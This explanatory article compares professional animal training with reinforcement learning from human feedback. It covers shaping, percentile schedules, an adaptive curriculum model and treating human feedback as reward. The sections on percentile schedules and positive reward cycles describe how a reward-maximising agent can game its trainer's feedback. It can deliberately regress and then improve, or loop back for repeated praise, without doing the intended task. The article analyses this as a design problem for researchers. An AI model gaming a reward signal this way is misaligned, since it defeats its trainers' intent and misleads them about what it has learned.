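# What professional animal training shows about how people give reward signals to learning agents

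## The basic ideas of training by reward

Animal trainers and some machine-learning researchers work on versions of the same problem, which is how to get a learner to behave in a certain way using little more than signals of approval and disapproval. Trainers use food, toys, praise and clicks. The corresponding field in machine learning is reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward is a number, which usually comes from a rule written by a programmer or from a game's score. A person can also supply it by watching the agent and pressing a button, which would let people who cannot program teach a robot.

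Simple reward signals can teach animals complex tasks. The programme described in *Thyroid and Lipid Status in Guide Dogs During Training* used food to teach dogs to lead a person in a straight line, stop where the ground changes height and avoid overhead obstacles. Ronin, an African giant pouched rat, found 109 landmines in Cambodia between August 2021 and February 2025, according to Guinness World Records' *Most landmines detected by a rat*. APOPO, the nonprofit that trained him, explains in *HeroRAT Ronin Breaks Guinness World Records® title* that its method uses a click followed by a treat such as banana or peanuts.

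Reinforcement learning with a human trainer has a poorer record than animal training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites working animals as proof that people can train complex behaviour with simple signals, but notes that traditional algorithms had had only "limited success" when people provided the reward. An experiment in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this is not only because animals learn better than programs. In the experiment, 180 online participants tried to teach a virtual dog to follow a path and enter a house in a world of nine tiles. Some of the dogs treated feedback as a reward to maximise, and participants got them to stay on the path but could not teach them the complete task. Other dogs treated feedback as a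 hint about which action was correct, and participants succeeded in teaching them the complete task. All the dogs were simple programs, and in simulations the reward-maximising ones learned the task perfectly well from a different pattern of feedback. So a good part of the trouble comes from a mismatch between what people mean by their signals and how the algorithm interprets them.

### How a reinforcement learner works

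At each step the agent is in some situation $s$ (technically, a "state"), takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and finds itself in a new situation $s'$. Its policy $\pi$ is its current way of behaving, and $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. A policy doesn't have to be good, so even an untrained dog has one.

The agent tries to collect a large total reward over time, but later rewards count for less. It multiplies a reward that is $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29 now. As a rule of thumb, the agent effectively looks $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is ten steps at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. An agent with a high $\gamma$ will choose an action that brings a scolding now if enough praise follows.

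Because consequences arrive late, the immediate reward is a poor guide to what to do, and most algorithms estimate longer-run quantities instead. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the discounted total that the agent can expect from situation $s$ onwards if it follows its policy. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and follows its policy after that. The two depend on each other:

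$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\right], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The second equation makes the state value an average of the action values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. Subtracting that average from an action value gives the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than what the current policy would achieve in the same situation.

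An example adapted from MacGlashan and colleagues illustrates the difference. A dog has to walk home past a flowerbed. The bad route goes straight through the flowers, the alright route makes a detour around them, and the good route is the shortest path that avoids them. Suppose the three routes are worth 0, 6 and 10 to the owner. (The study used these routes, but the values are invented for illustration.) If choosing a route is a single action that settles the whole walk, these numbers are the action values at the starting point, whatever the dog's habits.

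Suppose the dog takes the bad route on half its walks, the alright route on three in ten and the good route on two in ten. The state value is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 10 = 3.8$, and the advantage of the alright route is $6 - 3.8 = 2.2$. Some weeks later, the dog always takes the good route, so the state value is 10 and the advantage of the alright route is $6 - 10 = -4$. The alright route is still worth 6, but its advantage has fallen because the dog's habits have changed.

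The agent starts out knowing none of these numbers and has to estimate them from experience. This means sometimes trying actions that look inferior, since a dog that never tries the good route cannot find out what it is worth. With a human trainer, the 0, 6 and 10 are in the owner's head, and the dog receives only what the owner says or hands over. The designer of a learning algorithm has to decide which of the quantities above that signal represents.

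### What animal trainers mean by reinforcement

Most professional training draws on operant conditioning, which is learning from the consequences of behaviour. Hall, Johnston and colleagues (2021) give the standard definitions in *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century*. Reinforcement is a consequence that makes a behaviour more likely in future, and punishment is one that makes it less likely. "Positive" and "negative" refer only to whether the consequence adds something or takes something away, so negative reinforcement is not punishment. AZA/AAZK's *Animal Training Terms & Definitions*, a glossary for zoo and aquarium staff, gives the example of a keeper who holds an animal firmly for a medical examination and relaxes the grip when it stops struggling. This strengthens the animal's habit of keeping still.

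These definitions depend on what happens to the behaviour. If a biscuit does not make the behaviour more frequent, it was not a reinforcer, whatever the trainer hoped. The same glossary describes a lion whose favourite reinforcer is goats' milk. If the lion has had milk all day, milk will not bring it in from its enclosure in the evening. A reinforcement-learning agent never becomes sated in this way, because its designers have built it to seek only the reward number. The everyday word "reward" is looser than either term. *Explosive Detection Dogs* reports the American Psychological Association's definition, in which the word refers to what the giver intends, whether or not the behaviour changes.

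Extinction means withholding the reinforcer that has kept a behaviour going. The behaviour often becomes more frequent for a while and then fades. Hall and colleagues note that it fades more slowly if the trainer had been reinforcing only some of the correct responses. An animal that expects food can therefore learn from not receiving it.

Food is a primary reinforcer, meaning that it works without any training. A conditioned reinforcer works through its association with something that is already reinforcing. The usual example is the marker, a brief signal such as a click or whistle that tells the animal which act earned the food that follows. The trainer first pairs the click with food until the click predicts the food. According to *Function matters*, a review by Dorey and Cox (2018), B. F. Skinner, the psychologist most closely associated with operant conditioning, recommended the method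 in *Scientific American* in 1951 because food often cannot reach the animal quickly enough, while a sound can from almost any position. The review is otherwise skeptical about clickers, having found only one controlled study in which a clicker sped up learning. That study was on dwarf goats, and the experimenters had also sounded a different tone after errors, so the click may not have caused the improvement. *The click is not the trick*, published in 2021, reached a similar conclusion about dogs.

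Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues (2025) got a different result in a later experiment, *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs*. They trained 28 young Labradors to find an odour and sit facing its source, half with a clicker and half without, and rewarded both groups with a ball. In the last and most demanding stage of training, the clicker group needed 36 trials on average and the other group 68. The click came about one second after a correct response, whereas the ball took more than three seconds to arrive in both groups. In those extra seconds, a dog can turn its head or back away, and the trainer can end up reinforcing that instead.

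Delay probably explains much of the disagreement. Most of the earlier studies used simple tasks and gave the food at once, so a click could add little. When the food is delayed by five seconds, a signal can have a very large effect. *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities* cites an experiment in which rats given an immediate signal learned a discrimination in about 20 trials, while rats without one took a median of 580.

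It is less clear whether the click is itself a reinforcer or mainly information about which act counted. When Lazarowski and colleagues withheld the ball from all the dogs, those that still heard clicks went on alerting to the odour on 98% of trials, compared with 85% for the rest. This is consistent with the click being a conditioned reinforcer. But Dorey and Cox had already pointed out that, in tests of this kind, a session with clicks is more like ordinary training than a silent one, so the animal may take longer to notice that anything has changed.

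### Two meanings of "shaping"

In animal training, shaping means building a behaviour by reinforcing successive approximations to it. In the zoo glossary's example, a trainer who wants a bird to stand on a scale first reinforces any movement towards the scale, then a touch with one foot, and eventually only two feet on the scale. The criterion is the standard a response must meet at a given moment. It rises as the bird improves, so a response that earned food early in training may earn nothing later.

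Programmers use "shaping" differently. In reward shaping, they add extra reward to the one that defines the task, to speed up learning. For example, an agent rewarded only for reaching a goal might also get a small bonus for every step towards it. The bonus usually follows a fixed rule, and the agent can keep collecting it long after it has mastered the step. "Policy shaping" is the name of a family of algorithms, but MacGlashan and colleagues also use the term for a way of giving feedback that closely resembles what the bird's trainer does.

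### Three readings of "good dog"

Here, "feedback" means any signal of approval or disapproval that a person gives about a learner's behaviour, regardless of how the signal is interpreted. There are three main interpretations.

- Feedback is a reward, and the learner should collect as much of it as possible over time.
- Feedback is a fixed verdict, which marks an action as right or wrong for the task however the learner usually behaves.
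- Feedback is a comparison, which tells the learner whether an action was better or worse than its current behaviour (the advantage is the natural mathematical model of this).

Suppose the dog has trampled the flowers every day for a week and today takes the alright route. The owner says "good dog". On the first view, the dog should add the praise to its total and look for ways to get more. It may take the alright route again tomorrow, or it may go back to the start of the path to earn the same praise twice. On the second view, the dog should conclude that the alright route is the correct one, so it has no reason to look further. On the third view, the dog should take the alright route more often than before, but allow that another route may be better still. If the owner later says nothing when the dog takes the same route, the dog need not conclude, on this third view, that the owner has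 made a mistake.

Each view has a counterpart in the technical literature. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) sets a person's rating of a stretch of behaviour equal to its reward. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes methods that treat feedback as a label on the action, "right" or "wrong", and allow for some probability that the trainer's label is wrong. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) distinguish reward, policy and advantage feedback, which correspond to the three views. They left open which kind people give and designed an algorithm that they proved converges under all three, reasoning that an agent has to cope with whatever scheme its trainer uses.

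### Who gives the feedback

The evidence on what people actually do comes from several quite different groups, and a finding about one does not automatically hold for another.

Professional trainers have the most practice. According to Hall and colleagues, the Seeing Eye and two other large American assistance-dog organisations require their instructors to complete three to four years of specialised training, whatever their earlier experience. Professionals' methods vary, though, and are not always scientific. Trainers learned many of these methods from one another, and a 1910 manual that relied heavily on compulsion still influences police and military work.

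Pet owners and online participants are both lay trainers, people without professional training experience, but their situations have little in common. The owners in *Effect of Attentional Bias on the 3D Rotated Objects Recognition Ability* used a clicker and food to teach their own dogs to touch a target, and a real dog can get bored or full. The online participants in the experiments of MacGlashan, Ho and their colleagues watched a cartoon dog cross a grid and chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock to treats. In some of those experiments, the dog followed a script whatever the participant did. MacGlashan and colleagues also had a co-author train a physical robot, but that person belongs to neither group because they knew exactly how the algorithm worked.

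Raters of AI output resemble the dog trainer even less. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes one common arrangement, in which a person looks at two behaviours side by side and picks the better one. Developers can then fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts such judgements and stands in for the person during training. The rater compares the two behaviours with each other, whereas the third view involves comparing a behaviour with how the learner usually behaves. An owner who has walked the dog home every day for a week knows well how it usually behaves, but a rater looking at two outputs may have no idea what is usual for the learner.

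## How professional trainers build a behaviour step by step

Suppose a trainer wants a dog to turn a full circle to the right on the word "spin". Few dogs do this unprompted, so waiting for a full circle before giving any food may take a long time. With shaping, the trainer can start by rewarding a glance to the right. In a 1951 article, Skinner gave readers almost the same exercise, teaching a dog to lift its head and turn around to the right. A year later, as Dorey and Cox recount, a journalist from *Look* magazine brought him a Dalmatian and challenged him to make it run up a wall. Twenty minutes later the dog was jumping up the wall, with a camera flash as the marker.

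Most of what is known about how professional trainers build a behaviour step by step comes from their descriptions of their own work. *The Ten Laws of Shaping* lists the rules that Karen Pryor, a former dolphin trainer, first published in 1984. Bob Bailey, in *Practices Of Operant Conditioning, or Animal Training*, presents the methods of Animal Behavior Enterprises, a company that Keller and Marian Breland started in 1947 and that he later joined. Steve Martin, in *The Top 10 Behaviors of Expert Animal Trainers*, draws on more than 40 years of training animals. These accounts are based on long experience and agree on many points, but they contain almost no figures. Martin says that his list is his own point of view and that the profession has no agreed criteria for who counts as an expert. The measured evidence consists of only a few small studies of animals and people and one set of computer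 simulations.

### The first approximation

The first thing the trainer rewards has to be something the animal already does. Bailey describes training as a path from "what I have" to "what I want", and tells trainers to begin by watching what the animal offers. Lori Chamberland, in *The 10 Laws of Shaping Revisited*, warns that trainers often miss the first chance to reward because they are not ready. If a dog sniffs at a mat and hears no click, it may conclude that the mat has nothing to do with the task and try something else. Similarly, if the trainer is still reaching for the food when the dog first glances right, the dog may lie down next.

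*Previous experience with delays affects delay discounting in animal model of ADHD* describes how experimenters used shaping to train thirsty rats to press a lever. They gave each rat a drop of water at first for being near the lever, then only for touching it, and finally only for pushing it. By the third day all the rats were pressing steadily, and they produced 99.2% of the water deliveries themselves. The experimenters needed lever-pressing rats for another purpose, so they did not compare shaping with any other method.

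Trainers have other ways to get a behaviour started. In capturing, the trainer waits for the animal to perform the whole behaviour and immediately rewards it. This suits behaviours that animals do anyway, such as sitting. In luring, the trainer uses food to draw the animal through the movement. Moving a treat in a circle just ahead of a dog's nose can produce a complete spin on the first attempt. Targeting is similar, except that the animal follows or touches an object instead of food. MacGlashan and colleagues used a lure to train a robot.

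A dog trained with a lure may learn to follow the food instead of learning to spin. Bailey therefore advises trainers to remove the lure quickly and give a separate reward at the end. Martin recommends withdrawing any prompt as soon as the animal performs without hesitation, because otherwise the animal comes to depend on it.

Bailey ranks shaping last among these methods. He would first try to capture the behaviour, then rearrange the surroundings to make it more likely, then try prompts, targets and lures. He considers shaping slow and often inefficient, but calls it the best demonstration of a trainer's skill.

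What a reward means depends on the training method. A trainer who captures a sit rewards the same thing on the first day and the last, so "good dog" can mean "correct" throughout. This is largely true of a lured spin too, since the dog completes the circle from the start. In shaping, the trainer rewards things that are plainly not the finished behaviour and later stops rewarding them. Professional training therefore includes both feedback with a fixed standard and feedback whose standard changes, and an algorithm designer who wants to copy "what animal trainers do" has to say which method they mean.

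### Raising the criterion

In Skinner's instructions for the head-lifting exercise, the trainer raises the standard gradually. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall and rewards the dog whenever its head goes above it. Soon the head is above the line much more often, and the trainer chooses a slightly higher one. This works because behaviour varies. The dog lifts its head to a slightly different height each time, and rewarding the higher lifts moves the whole range upwards, so heights that used to be rare become common and the dog starts to reach new ones.

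Pryor's first rule is to raise the criterion in steps small enough that the animal always has a realistic chance of earning a reward. She also advises working on one aspect of the behaviour at a time. A trainer who wants the spin to be both fast and tight would work on speed first, then accept slower spins for a while when starting on tightness. This makes sense because a dog trained on both at once would get nothing whether it turned too slowly or too wide, and couldn't tell which fault was responsible.

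Bailey says that if the criterion is too high, the animal earns few rewards and finds something better to do, and if it is too low, the trainer is rewarding behaviour that nobody wants. He also advises trainers to use as few steps as possible and not to strengthen the intermediate ones more than necessary, which is in tension with Pryor's first rule. The more often a trainer has rewarded a response, the longer it persists without reward, so a dog that has earned food for two hundred quarter turns will go on offering quarter turns for some time. Skinner had a similar concern, and told readers who had taught a dog to touch a cupboard handle to let that habit die out before they taught it anything else.

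Bailey also reports that his company's data "demonstrated clearly" that rewarding unwanted behaviour did more harm than failing to reward wanted behaviour. His slides give no numbers, so this is best treated as an experienced trainer's account of the data.

Pryor's original third rule was to reward the current response only some of the time before raising the criterion, so that the animal would get used to missing rewards and not be upset when it went up. According to Chamberland, who worked with Pryor on the revision, they dropped this rule because it contradicted what Pryor's academy taught, which was to reward every success at the current step. They reasoned that animals and trainers are inconsistent enough for the animal to miss some rewards anyway.

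The revision also reflects a changed view of frustration. Some trainers used to withhold rewards deliberately, because a frustrated animal often tries harder and they could then reward the more vigorous response. Chamberland advises against this, saying that it slows learning and can make the animal aggressive or cause it to give up. She bases this on experience and general knowledge about extinction, and cites no experiment comparing the old rule with the new one. Pryor herself suggested calling the rules "principles" instead of laws.

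*Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* describes how experimenters used negative reinforcement to teach two sheep, Fauna and Forrest, to approach a trainer. For the first ten sessions, both sheep mostly moved away. The experimenters then made "moving toward" the criterion, and Fauna met it on 90% of trials. Forrest sometimes followed her, but in two of the three sessions he spent most trials neither facing the trainer nor approaching. The sample is small, but the result illustrates why trainers set the standard by the individual animal, since the same criterion was easy for Fauna and too hard for Forrest.

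### Going back a step

Trainers also sometimes lower the criterion. *Don't shoot the dog book notes* (2017), a reader's summary of Pryor's book, includes her rule that when a behaviour deteriorates, the trainer should "go back to kindergarten" and quickly review the whole process. The phrase dates from her dolphin training. Stale Cheerios' *training tips going back to kindergarten* describes how, in her first book, she temporarily relaxed her existing standards whenever she added a new requirement.

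In 2014 Pryor extended this advice to cover any change. *Recognizing New Criteria* explains that trainers often add a new criterion without noticing. For example, a trainer who moves from a quiet kitchen to a busy park may feel that nothing has changed, but the dog now has to spin despite distractions such as squirrels. A sensible trainer would accept a half turn again for a few minutes.

So a half turn might earn food in the first week, nothing in the second and food again in the third. Each decision would be right for the dog's ability at the time, but someone who saw only the record of rewards might think the trainer was careless.

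Trainers differ in how they decide when to step back. Bailey thinks a well-planned trial is worth repeating after one failure, but he stops to reassess after two in a row. The dog trainer Jean Donaldson counts successes in sets of five attempts. She moves to a harder step after four or five successes, repeats the same step after three and moves to an easier one after two or fewer. Martin relies more on watching the animal. He calls a training plan an educated guess because the animal brings half of the information to the session, and he blames the trainer when a session goes badly.

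If an animal's attention starts to fade, Martin would also change the reward, giving food more often or giving more or better food, so that the animal is still engaged when the session ends. A larger reward can therefore follow a response that was no better than the one before, because the animal was losing interest.

### Adding the cue

Once the dog spins readily, the trainer can add a spoken cue. A common method is to say "spin" just before the dog turns and then reward the turn. After some repetitions, the trainer stops rewarding spins the dog makes without hearing the word. Dorey and Cox describe a cue as a signal of which behaviour will be reinforced, so a cue in this sense is not an order. When the dog spins after the word and not otherwise, psychologists say the behaviour is under stimulus control.

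At this stage even a perfect response can go unrewarded. A full, fast, tight spin that earned the best treats last week now earns nothing unless the trainer gave the spoken cue first. The spin is no worse, but the trainer now also requires it to happen at the right time.

Martin gives the cue when the animal looks to him for information. An animal that is eating or looking away will probably miss the cue, and each miss makes the cue a weaker predictor of food. He also allows only a short time for the response, which encourages the animal to respond quickly. Chamberland recommends that one person shape the behaviour from start to finish and that others take over only when it is under stimulus control. Two trainers could easily apply different criteria while the criterion is still changing, but they have much less to disagree about once the dog has learned to spin on cue.

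### Percentile schedules

Pryor's "small enough" and Bailey's "minimum number of steps" leave the size of each step to the trainer's judgement, while percentile schedules set it by formula. Galbicka recommended these schedules for practical settings in *Shaping in the 21st century*, after researchers had used them in the laboratory for two decades. They appealed because every trainer could apply the same rule and the standard for reward would still depend on the individual learner.

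The trainer measures each response, keeps the last $m$ measurements and ranks them from lowest to highest. The next response earns a reward if it beats the $k$-th lowest, where

$$k = (m + 1)(1 - w)$$

and $w$ is the share of responses that the trainer intends to reward. The formula follows from a simple argument. If the learner's behaviour is not changing, a new response is equally likely to land in any of the $m+1$ possible places among the last $m$. It beats the $k$-th lowest in $m+1-k$ of those places, so its chance of a reward is $(m+1-k)/(m+1)$. Setting this equal to $w$ and solving for $k$ gives the formula.

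Suppose the trainer keeps the last nine turns and wants to reward 40% of them. Then $m = 9$, $w = 0.4$ and $k = 10 \times 0.6 = 6$, so each turn has to beat the sixth lowest of the last nine. The figures below are invented.

| Stage | Last nine turns, in degrees | Sixth lowest | A turn of 80 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 10, 20, 25, 30, 40, 45, 60, 70, 90 | 45 | Earns food |
| Later in training | 70, 90, 100, 120, 135, 150, 160, 180, 200 | 150 | Earns nothing |

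The 80-degree turn is the same poor spin both times, but early on it earns food because it is better than most of what the dog has been doing. So a reward in shaping means that the action was better than the learner's recent behaviour, not that it was correct. This is policy-dependent feedback, meaning that the feedback on an action depends on how the learner usually behaves at the time.

The advantage also depends on the learner's habits, but it measures how far an action is from the average. A percentile schedule compares the action with a chosen rank and gives only a yes or a no, so with $w = 0.4$, a turn can be slightly better than the dog's typical one and still earn nothing.

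Bailey warned about criteria that are too high or too low, and $w$ is the number that sets how high the criterion is. At $w = 0.8$, $k$ falls to 2, and the dog earns food for anything better than its second-worst recent turn. That keeps it interested but gives it little reason to improve. A low $w$ rewards only the best turns, so the dog goes for long stretches without food.

Researchers have used the same rule to set exercise goals for people. In a trial described in *Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives*, the researchers ranked a participant's last nine daily step counts and rounded the sixth lowest, 5,890, up to a goal of 5,900 for the next day. Each new count replaced the oldest one, so the goal could fall as well as rise. *An Adaptive Physical Activity Intervention for Overweight Adults* describes a trial that compared moving goals of this kind with a fixed goal of 10,000 steps.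 A day of 6,000 steps always misses the fixed goal, but it meets the moving goal if the person has been walking 4,000 steps a day and misses it if they have been walking 8,000.

If the number of past responses, $m$, is small, a few unusually bad attempts can lower the criterion. A large $m$ makes the criterion steadier but slower to reflect real improvement. Athens, Vollmer and St Peter Pipkin, in *Shaping academic task engagement with percentile schedules*, varied $m$ while using the method to increase the time four students spent engaged in schoolwork. The method worked best with a relatively large $m$ of 20 observations. With only four students, this result is weak evidence for the right number, and an animal that learns quickly within one session might need a smaller $m$.

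Because a percentile schedule rewards improvement, it also lets a learner that cares only about rewards collect more of them by repeatedly getting worse and then improving. A dog whose turns vary around the same average earns food on about 40% of attempts, however good or bad that average is. Suppose instead that a dog turns slightly further on each of 30 attempts, then drops back to its first small turn and starts again. In each new round, it earns nothing for the first six attempts because its recent good turns still set the standard. It then beats the standard on the other 24, so it earns food on 80% of its attempts. Nobody suggests that dogs plan this.

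### A model of when to make the task easier

The percentile rule sets a standard for each response, but many tasks have distinct levels, and the trainer has to decide when to move between them. In *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, Tong, Murthy and Reddy (2025) studied this decision by having one program, the teacher, choose the difficulty for another, the student. The teacher has to bring the student to a target success rate on the full task as quickly as possible, using only a record of the student's successes and failures.

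In the main version, the student has to perform $N$ correct actions in a row. An earlier preprint by Tong, Iyer and colleagues, also titled *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, gives the example of a dog that has to roll, fetch and sit. At level $k$ (here the number of actions required, not the rank in the percentile formula), the student earns a reward for getting the first $k$ actions right, and any mistake ends the attempt. The probability of a correct action at step $i$ is

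$$\sigma(q_i + \varepsilon), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the student's innate tendency to do the right thing and $q_i$ is what it has learned about that step. All the $q_i$ start at zero. Without shaping, long sequences are hopeless. A student with a 15% chance at each of ten steps would complete the sequence by luck less than once in a hundred million attempts.

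The obvious strategy is to add one step whenever the student's recent success rate passes a threshold. This works for students with a fairly strong innate tendency to take the right step, but fails abruptly when that tendency, $\varepsilon$, is below about −1.7, or a 15% chance of getting an untrained step right. A student guessing at random would be just above this cutoff with six options at each step and just below it with seven.

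The failure happens because the student adjusts the value of each action towards whatever follows it, which is either the reward or the learned value of the next action. The last action therefore gains value first, then the one before it, and so on back to the start. Suppose the student has mastered five steps and the teacher begins to require six. The student performs the first five correctly, gets the unfamiliar sixth wrong and earns nothing. The fifth action loses value, then the fourth, and this "extinction wave" continues backwards long after the failures that caused it. If the student finds the sixth action soon enough, a new wave of reinforcement restores the lost value. Otherwise, it unlearns what it already knew and may have to relearn the whole sequence.

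Tong and colleagues looked for a better teacher by using a planning algorithm that estimates the student's hidden state from its record and simulates the results of different choices. The resulting near-optimal teacher repeatedly returns to easier levels instead of raising the difficulty steadily. When the student shows serious extinction, the teacher lowers the difficulty quickly and waits for the student to relearn before raising it again. The easier tasks provide enough reinforcement to offset the extinction that the harder ones cause. This is close to Pryor's "kindergarten", although the algorithm was not given her rules.

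The planner needs a great deal of computation, so the researchers also developed a simple heuristic with three rules:

- Raise the difficulty when the success rate is high enough.
- Keep it the same when the success rate is lower but the student is still learning.
- Lower it when the success rate shows signs of significant extinction.

On ten-step sequences, this heuristic performed about as well as the planner wherever the planner was practical to run. It clearly beat the step-up-only strategy when the task was hard. It also beat four existing algorithms that choose whichever level the student is improving on fastest.

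Donaldson's count of five is based on how many attempts succeeded, while the heuristic's criterion for going back is based on whether the success rate is changing. If a dog improves from no successes in five to two in five, a trainer following Donaldson would make the task easier, but one using the heuristic would probably leave it unchanged. If a dog slips from five successes to three, a trainer following Donaldson would leave the task unchanged, but one using the heuristic might well go back a step. Tong and colleagues' search for the best rules selected the change in success, although a fixed lower threshold was also an option. That is a reason to try the idea with animals, though a trainer working from five attempts at a time would have a very noisy estimate of the trend.

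The researchers then applied the heuristic, with no further tuning, to neural-network students on two navigation tasks. In one, the student had to follow a winding, broken odour trail and received a reward only at the far end. Without a curriculum, it never reached the end within the training limit of about 1,000 rounds. A student taught with the heuristic learned the task, and did better than students whose teacher only moved up levels or chose them at random. The teacher that only moved up came fairly close, but its student forgot more during training. The heuristic also did best in the other task, finding a hidden source from occasional cues.

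In a further version, the teacher could also change the size of each step. Very small steps wasted time on unnecessary testing and large ones stalled learning, so the best teacher adjusted the step size to the student. This partly reconciles Pryor's small steps, which guard against stalling, with Bailey's few steps, which guard against wasted time.

All the students in this study were programs, and Tong and colleagues leave tests on laboratory animals to future work. They point to a task in which mice run through a virtual corridor, where experimenters already have to lower the difficulty frequently during weeks or months of training. The model also puts difficulty on a single scale, so for the odour trails they combined length, curvature and gaps, which Pryor would have trainers work on separately.

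The extinction wave depends on how the student interprets a missing reward. When the teacher goes from five steps to six, the first five actions are still required. The missing reward means only that five steps are no longer enough, but the student lowers its estimate of all five. A student that allowed for a rising criterion might lose less of what it had learned. Tong and colleagues did not build one and instead relied on the teacher to limit the loss.

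## The view that feedback is a reward to be maximised

The students in Tong and colleagues' simulations were reward maximisers, like most reinforcement-learning programs. The simplest way to let a person train such a program is to use the person's feedback as the reward, so that praise works like points in a video game.

### The case for treating feedback as reward

This view fits more than a century of research on animal learning. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) argues against it but first explains its appeal. Animals from sea slugs to chimpanzees repeat what turns out well and avoid what turns out badly, and the paper compares the place of this principle in psychology to that of gravity in physics. Brain imaging also suggests that people process a friendly face in some of the same regions as a material reward. If a rat learns from food dispensed by a machine, a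 separate theory for food given by hand seems unnecessary.

The view is also convenient, because the learner needs no model of the trainer. The designer puts the person's feedback $f$ in place of the reward in the equation for action values, here assuming that the learner takes the best action available next:

$$Q(s,a) = f + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

If feedback is treated as a reward, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from it. Value passes back from later actions to earlier ones, so the trainer does not have to comment on every step. A designer who instead treats feedback as a judgement of whether an action was correct must also specify, for example, how likely a trainer is to praise a correct action.

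### Two early successes

In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) tried the idea in public with a program of the same name in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people chatted in shared rooms. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users to each other, raising a topic from the *Boston Globe*, starting a word game called a roll call, or staying silent. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and a hug or a spank counted as a weaker signal. Cobot learned separate values for each user and blended the policies it had learned for whoever was in the room.

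Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received feedback on about one in twenty, from 254 users. Most users gave very little, and for most of them Cobot's policy stayed close to choosing at random, except for a few dedicated trainers. "User M" gave feedback 594 times and clearly liked roll calls, and Cobot learned to choose them for M with a probability of 0.99. "User S" gave feedback only 69 times, but this still raised the probability of social commentary from 0.11 to 0.38.

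Yet Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues say this happened because users grew bored with tricks that had once amused them and because satisfied users stopped giving feedback. M and S both gave feedback less often as training went on, even though Cobot had learned what they liked. The decline was therefore partly a sign of success, although falling reward normally means that a reinforcement learner is getting worse.

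Ten years later, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues applied the same view to a simulated artificial arm in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011). A learning program had to turn muscle signals recorded from one able-bodied person's arm into movements of an elbow and a wrist. A user watched the simulated arm on a screen, with the target position drawn over it, and pressed keys to give a reward of 0.5 or −0.5. The program practised with each joint separately before it controlled both. After less than ten minutes of the user's time, the arm stayed on target for most of a test that used muscle signals from a different day.

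Both learners succeeded, but neither task was a hard test of the view. Cobot mostly had to find out which of nine actions a person liked. Ho and colleagues (2019) point out that in a single choice of this kind, a learner that collects rewards and a learner that reads them as signals will do the same thing. In the arm study, the user rewarded the arm for being where it should be, so an arm that stayed there to collect more reward was doing what the user wanted. That learner also looked only about half a second ahead, by the rule of thumb $1/(1-\gamma)$, because its discount factor was 0.99 and it updated every five milliseconds.

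### Positive reward cycles

The difficulty appears when a trainer rewards steps on the way to a goal. Ho and colleagues (2017) describe a pigeon that gets food for each step towards a button. If the pigeon is a reward maximiser, moving away from the button becomes valuable, because the pigeon can then approach again and get more food. This is a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain in reward.

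A small example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. A path into a house has two tiles, a start and a doorstep. The owner gives a dog praise worth 1 whenever it steps from the start to the doorstep, and a treat worth 2 when it enters the house, which ends the walk. The owner says nothing if the dog turns back.

Going straight in is worth $1 + 2\gamma$. Walking back and forth forever earns 1 on every second step, which is worth $1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma^2)$.

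| Discount factor | Going straight in | Walking back and forth | Treat needed to make going in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.33 | more than 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 2.80 | 5.26 | more than 4.74 |
| 0.99 | 2.98 | 50.25 | more than 49.75 |

A dog that gives little weight to future rewards goes into the house, while one that gives them much more weight stays on the path. At a discount factor of 0.99, the owner would need a treat worth nearly fifty times the praise to get the dog inside.

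The owner could also scold the dog for turning back. With a discount factor of 0.9, a scolding worth about −0.52 makes it better for the dog to go in. With 0.99, the scolding has to be about −0.95, which almost cancels the praise. This is manageable with two tiles, but a larger map has many ways back to an earlier point, and Ho and colleagues (2017) argue that every reward for progress may require several punishments elsewhere. The trainer has to foresee the loops or spot them as they happen, which takes more work as the task grows.

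A loop that yields a net gain does not always draw the learner away from the desired behaviour. In the first row of the table, the loop yields a gain, but entering the house is worth more. Ho and colleagues (2019) therefore use a stricter definition in their formal proof, which requires the loop to be worth more than the desired behaviour. If such a loop exists and the teacher's feedback never changes, a reward maximiser will not settle on the desired behaviour. Limiting the length of each session may not help, because a dog with enough steps can go round the loop first and still enter the house at the end.

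The table suggests that making the learner short-sighted is an easy remedy. With a discount factor of zero, the dog considers only the feedback on its next action, so it has no reason to go back for more praise. TAMER, an algorithm designed for human trainers, works this way. But such a learner no longer maximises reward over time, and it can no longer work out for itself which early steps lead to a later reward.

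### Rewards based on a potential

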